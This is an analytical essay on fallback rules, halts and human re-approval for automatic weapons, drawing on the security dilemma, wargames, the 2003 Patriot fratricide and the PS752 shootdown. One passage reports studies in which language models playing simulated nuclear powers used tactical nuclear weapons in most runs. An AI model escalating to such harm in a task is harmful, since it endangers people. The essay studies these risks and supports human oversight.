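A radar lock alone can draw fire, as it did in 2003 when an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. The southern ship's interceptor is also a problem because it flies toward the northern ship to meet the incoming missile. On the northern ship's radar, the interceptor may look much like the attack missile launched beside it.

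If the northern ship holds fire instead, the exchange ends after 10 seconds with the loss of a drone. If the southern ship holds fire, the drone flies past and takes its pictures. Either ship can therefore stop this exchange by holding fire, but it would then have no automatic defense if the other side really were attacking.

A simple formula shows how much one ship's fallback matters. Let n be the chance that the northern system answers a southern shot, and s the chance that the southern system answers a northern one. If each answer is a single shot, an exchange that begins with a southern shot has an average length of

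(1 + n) / (1 − ns)

If each system has a 90% chance of answering a shot, the exchange averages ten shots. If both chances are 50%, it averages two, and if the northern ship holds fire, there is only one shot. At one shot every 5 seconds, ten shots take 45 seconds, so the exchange could be over before either captain decides anything. If each answer consists of two shots, each of which may be answered, and the chance of an answer is above 50%, the exchange tends to grow until a ship sinks or runs out of ammunition.

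Afterwards, each ship's log would show the other side attacking first, because the northern log begins with the radar lock and the southern log with the drone. A captain who read only her own log before re-approving the system would have reason to think the fallback was too strict.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade.

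Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If attacking is easier, even a state that wants only to keep what it has may decide to strike first. If other states can't tell the postures apart, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and frighten each other. He called a situation with both problems "doubly dangerous". The same two conditions can describe encounters between halted weapons.

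| | Waiting costs a lot | Waiting costs little |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive acts look alike** | Doubly dangerous: supersonic missiles, with both ships free to fire at attackers and launchers | Tense but manageable: slow drones under the same broad rules, with time to call the other ship |
| **They look different** | Attack is possible, but defenders don't alarm each other: supersonic missiles, with both ships visibly limited to stopping munitions | Doubly stable: slow drones, and guns that cannot reach the other ship |

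Jervis also explained that a state able to survive a surprise attack does not have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger and can let the other side move first. But a state with vulnerable weapons may have to use them before an enemy destroys them. Missiles create this pressure to fire early when they are easy to destroy on the launcher, but not when they are merely easy to shoot down in flight. A patrol ship whose launchers sit unprotected on deck is therefore more dangerous in a crisis, even to itself, than one with the same missiles behind good defenses.

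His argument only partly applies to a single engagement. States usually have months or years to notice that a rival is buying offensive weapons and to ask about them through diplomats, but the two patrols have seconds. A machine that follows a fixed rule also won't respond to a friendly message unless its designers provided for one. But a government can change a weapon's rule before the patrol sails, which is much easier than rebuilding its navy.

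Jervis also compared weapons by their capabilities, whereas a fallback restricts how they are used. A ship with long-range missiles remains a threat even if its software currently allows it to fire only at incoming shells. He found naval forces particularly hard to classify as offensive or defensive, so his framework is least helpful for the kind of patrol described here.

### RAND's wargame

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues used a wargame to explore these dangers in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report for RAND, an American research organization. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had deployed many autonomous systems. A 2020 article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves.

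After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the American side launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in the blockade, and it failed.

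China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting aircraft, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. Some missiles got through the defenses, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

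RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in the field are machines, because people can stop to think and nobody dies when a machine is lost. China's side did the reverse, with AI making many decisions and people aboard the submarine. But relying on human decisions left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

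The moves in the exercise are less direct evidence for the mutual self-defense loop than RAND's conclusion might suggest. The fully autonomous missile defenses did not provoke anyone. The Foundation's article does not identify which shots machines fired on their own, and it attributes the escalation partly to the confusing blockade and to the ease of attacking something with nobody aboard. This last point applies to the two patrols, because a gun crew or a programmer may be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed helicopter, but the drone's owner may still count it as an attack.

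A single game also cannot show how much the machines affected the outcome. RAND called its report exploratory, and other players might have made different choices. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, changing only the weapons' settings.

### More recent games

No published wargame appears to test whether two sides whose weapons fall back to self-defense can still escalate. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a related game he joined in fall 2025 at Stanford's Hoover Institution. His group played Chinese military leaders deciding whether to switch on an AI hub that coordinated the defenses of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests. The players turned it on but required a person to give the final order to fire.

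In the game's script, the hub malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American ship, killing several people. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two sides came close to war. Because the malfunction was scripted, the game shows how players react to an accidental attack but not how often one would happen. Every group kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, so the game also cannot show whether another setting would have turned out better or worse. In such a crisis, the American side would know only that a Chinese ship had killed its sailors, and it would be hard to prove that a person had been kept in the loop.

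War games are much cheaper to repeat when language models play them. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put several models in charge of simulated nuclear powers. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports that those models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. League and Dawson ran their own border crisis game, and their models avoided war in two versions of it. In a third version, League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and warned that their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way.

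If the result holds up, a player's instructions can matter as much as the player's character, so the wording of a fallback is worth testing. But language models are doubtful stand-ins for officers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with human players in a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models and humans agreed on only about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness also changed with how the researchers set up the simulation. League and Dawson note that games with human players have their own bias, toward taking action.

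The alarming results may also come partly from the assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that warnings about AI and instability generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. But a captain who doesn't know how the other ship's machines will respond might keep her distance, which would prevent the first lock.

### What an opponent can see

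A fallback can calm an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, and most fallbacks are hard to see from outside.

| Fallback | What the other side can see | How it could misread this |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Nothing, until it attacks and gets no answer | As a ship waiting for a better shot |
| Self-defense only | Nothing, until the weapon fires | As an attack |
| Loiter | A drone circling in one place | As surveillance, or preparation for a strike |
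| Return | A drone or ship moving away | As weakness, or as a maneuver before another approach |
| Abort | A munition that turns away or explodes early | As a miss, or a malfunction |

The northern ship could make its restriction more visible by changing something the southern ship can observe, such as by switching off the radar that guides its weapons or by moving away. But switching the radar back on would use up part of the time budget, and moving away takes time and means leaving the water that its government sent it to patrol. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 4.6 km in 10 minutes, which gives it 93 more seconds against a drone flying at 50 meters per second but only 6 more against a supersonic missile.

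Jervis describes how, before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but could not start a fight. Any submarine captain could see this restraint from where the guns were. A software setting can't be seen from outside, and a crew can change it in seconds.

The same difficulty affects threats. In a 2019 paper that Keating summarizes, Horowitz imagined President John F. Kennedy programming ships during the Cuban Missile Crisis to fire automatically on any Soviet ship that tried to pass the blockade. The threat would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed the software would fire without asking Kennedy, and Kennedy would have had to trust it not to make a mistake. RAND's players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. China's lack of reaction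 to the fully autonomous missile defenses may mean the signal worked, nobody understood it, or it made no difference.

### Does a halt invite attack?

A secret halt carries little risk of inviting an attack, because an opponent can't exploit a halt it doesn't know about. Announcing the halt can prevent an attack if the southern captain is afraid of being hit first, since knowing that the northern missiles are on hold gives her time to think. But it can also invite an attack if her government has been waiting for an opening. The northern ship would then face the same problem as a ship whose enemy has learned how to provoke a halt.

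The northern captain usually can't tell whether her opponent is frightened or aggressive. She can reduce the risk by announcing only the part of the fallback that restricts attacks. Saying "We will not fire at your ship or aircraft unless you launch at us" reassures a frightened opponent without suggesting to an aggressive one that the northern ship is undefended. But an aggressor would make the same promise, so the southern captain should not rely on the promise alone.

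Behavior is more convincing than a radio message, especially when a side accepts a loss without retaliating. If the northern ship loses its drone and does not shoot back, the southern captain has strong evidence of restraint. She still can't be sure whether the cause was a fallback, a captain's decision or a broken launcher, so a message explaining the restraint helps. Washington and Moscow installed their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis because both had concluded they needed clearer ways to signal each other.

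Domestic politics can make a halt harder to announce. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness by coding stricter defense policies into drones that patrol a border. One violation triggers an automatic response, which triggers another response, and leaders who want to reverse the process look weak to their own citizens. The scenario is hypothetical, but a leader whose navy had just lost a drone would face the same pressure.

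A mutual fallback would avoid some of these problems because it would restrict both sides. Neither navy is likely to let the other inspect its targeting software, and an inspection would prove little about later versions. The two countries could instead agree on limits that radar can check, such as keeping drones 5 km from the other side's ships and not locking weapons radar onto them. Each side could then see a breach before anyone fired. In the patrol example, the drone's approach would have broken the agreement, and the southern ship could have protested by radio while the drone was still several kilometers away. Jervis's warning about agreements between states would still apply, since leaders cannot bind their successors or guarantee that they won't change their own minds.

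### Does narrow defense avoid the loop?

Defenders of automatic missile defense can reasonably reply that a weapon that destroys only incoming munitions cannot start an exchange, because it has nothing to shoot at until someone else fires. They can add that each missile it stops removes a reason for revenge. Jervis quotes a Spanish diplomat's remark that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", but he also reports the British Foreign Secretary's answer that some cases are clear even if the line between them is not.

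If both ships followed a munitions-only rule, the southern gun could not fire at the camera drone, so the exchange would never start. If the southern system mistook the drone for a missile and shot it down, the northern system could not fire back at the ship, so the machines would stop after one shot. If the object had been a crewed aircraft, as in the Tornado case, the dead pilot's government might still retaliate, but people would make that decision.

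The rule works much less well if only one ship adopts it. Suppose the southern ship does and then shoots down the drone by mistake. The northern ship fires a missile, and the southern ship intercepts it without attacking in return. The northern system classifies the approaching interceptor as another attack and launches again. This repeats until the northern ship runs out of missiles or the southern ship runs out of interceptors. An interceptor that misses may also keep flying toward the northern ship. Self-destruct fuzes and short-range guns reduce this danger.

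Narrow defenses can also reduce the pressure to strike first. Suppose each ship carries ten attack missiles, and every hit destroys one missile still aboard the other ship. Without interceptors, a ship that fires all ten first destroys all of the other ship's missiles and takes no hits. If each ship has six interceptors that never miss, four missiles get through. The attacked ship fires its remaining six, and the first ship stops them all. The ship that waits now loses four missiles instead of ten, so its captain has more reason to wait for better information. But if cheap decoys use up the interceptors beforehand, the pressure to strike first returns.

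Whether a defensive weapon alarms the other side also depends on what it protects. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield, even though antiaircraft weapons seem obviously defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come. In the nuclear case, some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities because a country that could shield its people from retaliation might be more willing to attack. They favored defenses around missile fields, which preserved the ability to strike back. An interceptor battery protecting a ship that stays in its own waters is therefore much less likely to alarm a neighbor than the same battery escorting a fleet toward the neighbor's coast, even if both run identical software.

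## How does the wait end, and what if nobody answers?

The wait should end when a person decides what the weapon may do next, but it can also end by mistake. In April 2003, an American officer's order to ready Patriot launchers set off a launch that killed a Navy pilot. In January 2020, by Iran's account, a missile operator near Tehran fired at an airliner with 176 people aboard after his message to headquarters did not get through.

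### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Hawley describes how, after the loss of Tornado ZG710, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further launch, so units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. This was a reasonable way to hold fire because the crews kept their radar picture and could return to action quickly.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning across central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary from US Central Command. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command center, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending. Each report made the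 operators "increasingly confident" in the others.

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Two interceptors destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's jet and killed him.

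| Launchers | Mode | What happens when the computer classifies a track as a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Automatic | It tracks the object but cannot fire |
| Ready | Semi-automatic | It waits for an operator to authorize the shot |
| Ready | Automatic | It fires unless an operator stops it |

The director seems to have expected the second row but got the third. To get the second, the batteries would have had to change modes before changing the launchers' status.

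The Washington Post, unlike Hawley, reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, and it does not mention standby. In *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television reporter who had traveled with the battalion cites unnamed sources who describe an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch. This supports Hawley's sequence of events, but his claim about what the director intended has no other public support.

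The accounts also disagree about what was on the radar. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators may never settle this. If Hawley is right, software better at telling jets from missiles might not have prevented the shot.

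Whatever caused the track, one short order both prepared the launchers and allowed the automatic mode to fire. A safer design would keep the computer's calculations, which crews need against ballistic missiles, but require a separate command to release a shot. In 2003 commanders could also have required the battery to answer aloud, "Ready will fire at one track now, confirm?" before it moved a launcher out of standby.

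Once a launcher is released in automatic mode, there may be no time to correct a mistake. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), on the site Military.com, quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss. The log records that a battery automatically engaged a nonexistent track and that the missile "fired before they could override".

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman later told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the director was apparently not reprimanded.

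The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, then went to the other extreme and took away all their authority to fire, even in self-defense. From then on, an Air Force controller had to authorize each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The decision did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

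### The operator who stopped waiting

Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and was expecting a counterstrike when Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) gives a timeline accurate to about three seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:23:48 | Air traffic control asks the Air Defense Coordination Center to clear the flight, and the center then does so |
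| 02:43:56 | A missile operator detects a target |
| 02:44:21 | He tries to report it to the same center, but the message does not get through |
| 02:44:41 | He fires a missile |
| 02:44:59 | The missile's fuze activates |
| 02:45:11 | He fires a second missile |
| 02:48:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator waited 20 seconds for an answer. According to the report, Iranian procedures forbid an operator from firing if he cannot reach the center and has not received a command to fire.

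His unit had moved earlier, and its crew had not properly realigned the system with north, which added 107 degrees to the direction of everything on the operator's screen. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast therefore looked like a target approaching Tehran from the southwest. The center had cleared this flight about 20 minutes earlier, but the operator's message would have placed it somewhere else, so a controller might not have connected the two. However, a controller who looked to the southwest and found nothing there would have had good reason to refuse permission.

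Iran's account needs checking because Iran's own forces fired the missiles. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, examined it closely.

| Iran's claim | What Canadian officials concluded |
|---|---|
| The unit was badly misaligned | Consistent with the system's technical specifications |
| The operator's message failed | Iran has not explained how or why |
| He needed a command to fire | Very likely, although Iran had probably delegated authority lower than usual during the alert |
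| He fired without one | Plausible, and nothing known contradicts it, but Iran has provided no evidence |
| A chain of errors centered on the operator explains the loss | Incomplete, because his superiors and the decision to keep the airspace open also contributed |

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called Iran's account of the failed message and the unauthorized shot plausible but unsupported. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which drew on classified intelligence, called Iran's explanation evasive. It noted that the operator's unit had been in place for six hours without correcting the misalignment, and argued that his immediate superiors should have noticed an error that large. Iran's account is the best available, but it rests largely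 on Iran's word.

If that account is right, Iran had a strict hold rule, and one person broke it by launching without a command, which nothing in the system prevented. In Iraq, by contrast, officers with orders to launch held fire, according to Riggs's sources. Their Patriot battery was about 100 miles south of the one that killed White, and its radar also began to show the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officers had more time than the battery closer to the front. They waited to check the flight data, and the pilot survived.

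Designers could take the choice away by building a launcher that cannot fire until it receives a code from headquarters. Such a lock would probably have saved PS752. It would also have left the unit defenseless against a real attack once its link failed, which is a serious drawback if the unit is protecting people. The lock may still be justified for a launcher beside a civilian airport.

### Four defaults for silence

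If nobody answers a request for re-approval, the simplest default is for the weapon to stay halted. A weapon that someone doubted then fires no new shots beyond what its fallback allows, however long the silence lasts. American bomber crews who turned back without a "go" word followed similar reasoning. For a weapon that defends people, the result depends on the fallback. If the fallback is self-defense only, the weapon can still shoot down an incoming missile. If the fallback is to hold fire, an enemy can keep the defense switched off for as long as it can jam the link. It is also hard for a person to hold fire when he believes a missile is on its way, as the PS752 operator apparently believed.

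A second possibility is for the weapon to move to stricter options as the silence continues, for example from circling to flying home. This suits a weapon sent to attack, because its information about the target gets older and there may no longer be anyone supervising it. It is riskier for a defensive weapon, because the danger may be growing while the weapon loses permissions. An enemy could jam the link, wait for the defense to step down, and then attack.

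**The crew can also keep the last status.** The weapons control status from before the halt stays in force, and the crew can fire by hand as that status allows while the automatic mode remains off. This resembles the Army's rule for units that lose contact with headquarters. It relies on the judgment of people on the spot, though their orders and their information about the airspace may be out of date. It makes little sense for an uncrewed launcher, because only the halted software could apply the status there, so keeping it would amount to resuming automatic operation.

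Resuming in full removes any reward for jamming and protects a crew whose captain is too busy to answer. Its supporters could add that silence is a warning. If officers put the chance that an attack is under way at 10%, and the link fails in half of all attacks and 5% of the time otherwise, silence raises that chance to about 53%. But silence does not make it more likely that the fault has gone away, or that a particular track is hostile rather than one of the many harmless ones. The operator who shot down PS752 had good reason to expect an attack, but the target was an airliner.

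Resuming automatically is easier to defend when the halt had a technical cause that a separate test can confirm is fixed. If a radar stopped because of a power cut, then restarts and correctly locates aircraft whose positions are known, resuming without a human reply adds little risk. A self-test can't resolve the doubt when a person halted the weapon because the target was uncertain.

Operators also need to know why they have had no reply. A display can show whether a request never arrived, arrived but has not been opened, or has been read and is still being considered. The operator should try another channel if the request never arrived, but wait, if there is time, when the commander is considering it. The Iranian report does not indicate that the operator knew his message had failed.

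Better communication links make unanswered requests less common. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that a Patriot battery in the war could be "very much alone", and that even its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak. The U.S. Army (2004) addressed this problem partly by adding satellite radio to the battalions' command centers.

### What a 60-second timeout does

Suppose the officer on the imagined ship halts the automatic defense and the ship holds fire. The request for re-approval expires after 60 seconds. The nearest track is a subsonic missile 18 km away, flying at 300 meters per second, so it will also arrive in 60 seconds. The interceptors, the time to check each result and the 70% chance of success per shot are the same as in the earlier example, and every interception must happen at least 1 km from the ship.

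| Seconds after the halt | Distance of the missile | Shots still possible | Chance that it gets through | A sensible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 km | 5 | 0.2% | Send the request to the captain |
| 15 | 13.5 km | 4 | 0.8% | If there is no answer, also ask a second officer |
| 30 | 9 km | 3 | 2.7% | Warn the crew that the deadline is near |
| 45 | 4.5 km | 2 | 9% | Allow self-defense against this missile only |
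| 50 | 3 km | 1 | 30% | |
| 56 | 1.2 km | 0 | 100% | |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | | The request expires as the missile hits |

A 60-second timeout is too long here, because the ship loses its last shot before the default takes effect. The deadline should come from the time budget. If the commander wants to keep two shots, the self-defense exception has to begin within 47 seconds, and the table uses 45 to leave a small margin. The request can stay open afterwards, because the captain still has to decide about the rest of the system.

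The captain also has less than 45 seconds to decide. If the request takes 10 seconds to reach her and her answer takes 5 seconds to take effect, she has 30 seconds to think. Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot crew needs 10 to 60 seconds just to verify and identify a track, and a careful approver would have to repeat part of that work.

Asking a second officer helps if the two officers fail to answer for unrelated reasons. In that case, if each has an 80% chance of answering in time, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But jamming or an explosion in the command center could silence both.

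Suppose the system destroys the missile and the captain has still not answered after 60 seconds. If it stays in self-defense only, it can engage the next attacker while leaving the slow, climbing track alone. Dropping to hold fire would strip the ship of its defense during a raid. Keeping the last status would let the crew shoot by hand, but they were already failing to do that fast enough. Resuming in full would let the system fire at the same strange track that worried the officer, with no new information about it. Staying in self-defense only is therefore the best default in this case.

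A 60-second wait would be needlessly short for an attack drone with enough fuel to circle for 18 minutes. Its commander may need five minutes to find out whether the target has moved, and during that time the drone only burns fuel and becomes somewhat less safe.

### What the approver needs to see

The approver first needs to know what triggered the halt. "System halted by operator" is too vague. From a message like "Officer doubts track 14, slow and climbing, labeled as a missile," the captain can ask the right question and see whether the problem may affect other tracks.

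She also needs to see what has changed since then, and whether the new evidence is independent of the old. The operators in the F/A-18 case had several reports of the same missile, which seemed to confirm each other. As with combined firing rules, a second report adds little if the same interference or software flaw could have caused both. The display should therefore group reports by source, so that three reports from Patriot radars do not look like three independent confirmations.

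Patriot operators had a more independent check in 2003. Riggs writes that an operator could press a tab to see whether an object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could look. The approver's screen could show speed, height and any friendly signal automatically. The Iranian report says that PS752 was sending normal transponder signals when the operator fired.

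Finally, the approver has to see what her approval would release. If the tactical director's screen had shown "2 launchers will fire at 1 track immediately", the order to bring launchers to ready would have been hard to misunderstand. For an automatic system, the preview should show every track that currently meets the criteria for fire, the number of interceptors that would launch in the next few seconds, and how long the approval lasts. The list can change while she reads it, so her approval should cover only what was on the screen, and anything new should need a separate request.

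The person who re-approves the weapon should be able to halt it again with one action, since an approval can turn out to be wrong within seconds. On the cruiser Gettysburg, according to Air Force Times, nearly five minutes passed after the first report without an order to stop.

### One track, one sector or everything

Suppose ten supersonic missiles are approaching the imagined ship, which has 40 friendly aircraft around it. One sector of the sky contains six of the missiles and five of the aircraft. The software has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each friendly aircraft as a missile, and the captain needs 5 seconds for each decision.

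| Approval covers | Decisions for all ten missiles | Friendly aircraft exposed | Chance that the software would target at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One track | 10, taking 50 seconds | Only one that she approves by mistake | Depends on her own check |
| One sector | 1 for six missiles, with four left over | 5 | 10% |
| Everything | 1 | 40 | 55% |

Approving single tracks is safest for friendly aircraft, but the missiles arrive 35 seconds after detection, so the captain would have time to decide on at most seven of them. Approving everything at once saves time but exposes every pilot in the area to the software's errors. Approving one sector is a compromise that works only if friendly aircraft mostly stay out of that sector, which is a reason to plan their routes with halts in mind.

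The independence assumption fails if a single fault affects all tracks. With the misalignment that Iran reported, approving the southwestern sector on the operator's screen would have led the weapon to fire on aircraft that were really in the southeast. Sector approval is therefore unsafe after any fault in direction or location. Approving tracks one at a time helps little, because every track is in the wrong place, so someone has to fix the alignment first. If the fault concerns one unusual object, the captain can re-approve everything except objects of that type.

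An approval can also have a time limit. If it covers only the next 60 seconds, it lasts for the current raid and then lapses, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The order in the F/A-18 case had no such limits. It let the batteries fire at anything their automatic mode would accept as a target, including any other friendly jet that appeared as a missile.

### How well people supervise under pressure

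Human re-approval is valuable only if the person actually reviews the decision. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports on the most detailed study of the Patriot crews. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, had asked why operators showed a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation".

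Over the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read the reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and work. They then identified a chain of causes. Designers had automated many functions without working out what was left for the operators or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but this information was not included in training. Training rewarded mastering routine drills, which reinforced the Army's habit of trusting the system. Inexperienced soldiers also tended to fill key positions in the chain of command.

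The result was *automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on the machine that leads people to monitor it less and accept its recommendations. An Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

This investigation covered only known accidents, so it cannot show how often crews approve wrong recommendations. The team had no comparison group of better-trained crews, and some of its evidence comes from classified reports that outsiders cannot check. Researchers could measure that rate better by giving many crews the same mixture of correct and faulty recommendations, varying the time allowed, and counting both the wrong approvals and the missiles the crews failed to stop. Hawley's explanation is still persuasive because it fits earlier tests. He had also warned the Army about the same problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

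More training has helped only partly. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army now taught crews to question the computer's classification, but that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when a test went off script. He concluded that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Operators who have watched a machine for hours also take longer to notice a problem and to take over. Adding an approval button to a halted weapon may therefore change very little.

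Closer human control also has drawbacks. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight for Patriot but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. Hawley agrees that people who distrust the automation during a mass attack can hold it back too much. Both points support deciding carefully, before a raid arrives, which targets the weapon may engage without re-approval.

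### When re-approval becomes a reflex

If 98 of every 100 halts are needless, a captain who approves every request without reading it will be right 98% of the time. Her record will look excellent, but the halt exists to catch the two cases she gets wrong. Frequent false alarms therefore weaken a re-approval rule even if everyone follows it.

Operators can also refuse to fire by reflex. According to Riggs's sources, on the day after White's death the battery involved saw 15 supposed ballistic missiles on its radar at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft, so the decision was right. If one had been a real missile, the same distrust could have led to deaths. In about a day, the battery had gone from firing before anyone checked the data to ignoring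 every alarm.

A fix can also be undone over time. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes Patriot units in the 1991 Gulf War whose soldiers had no role in the decision to fire. After the system reacted to nonexistent missiles, units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided whether to fire. The Defense Science Board found that by 2003 the operating procedure was again largely automatic.

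Commanders can look for signs of reflex approval in their own logs. If a request takes 10 seconds to read and most approvals come within 2, the approver is not reading. Spending the same time on easy and difficult requests, or never refusing one, is also suspicious. Commanders can test for reflex approval directly by putting deliberately faulty requests into drills. An approver who catches half of them has about a 3% chance of approving five in a row, so anyone who does so probably isn't checking.

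A forced pause before the approval button works would make some people read more carefully, but it has to fit within the time available. On the imagined ship, a 5-second pause that began 45 seconds after the halt would leave time for only one of the two remaining shots.
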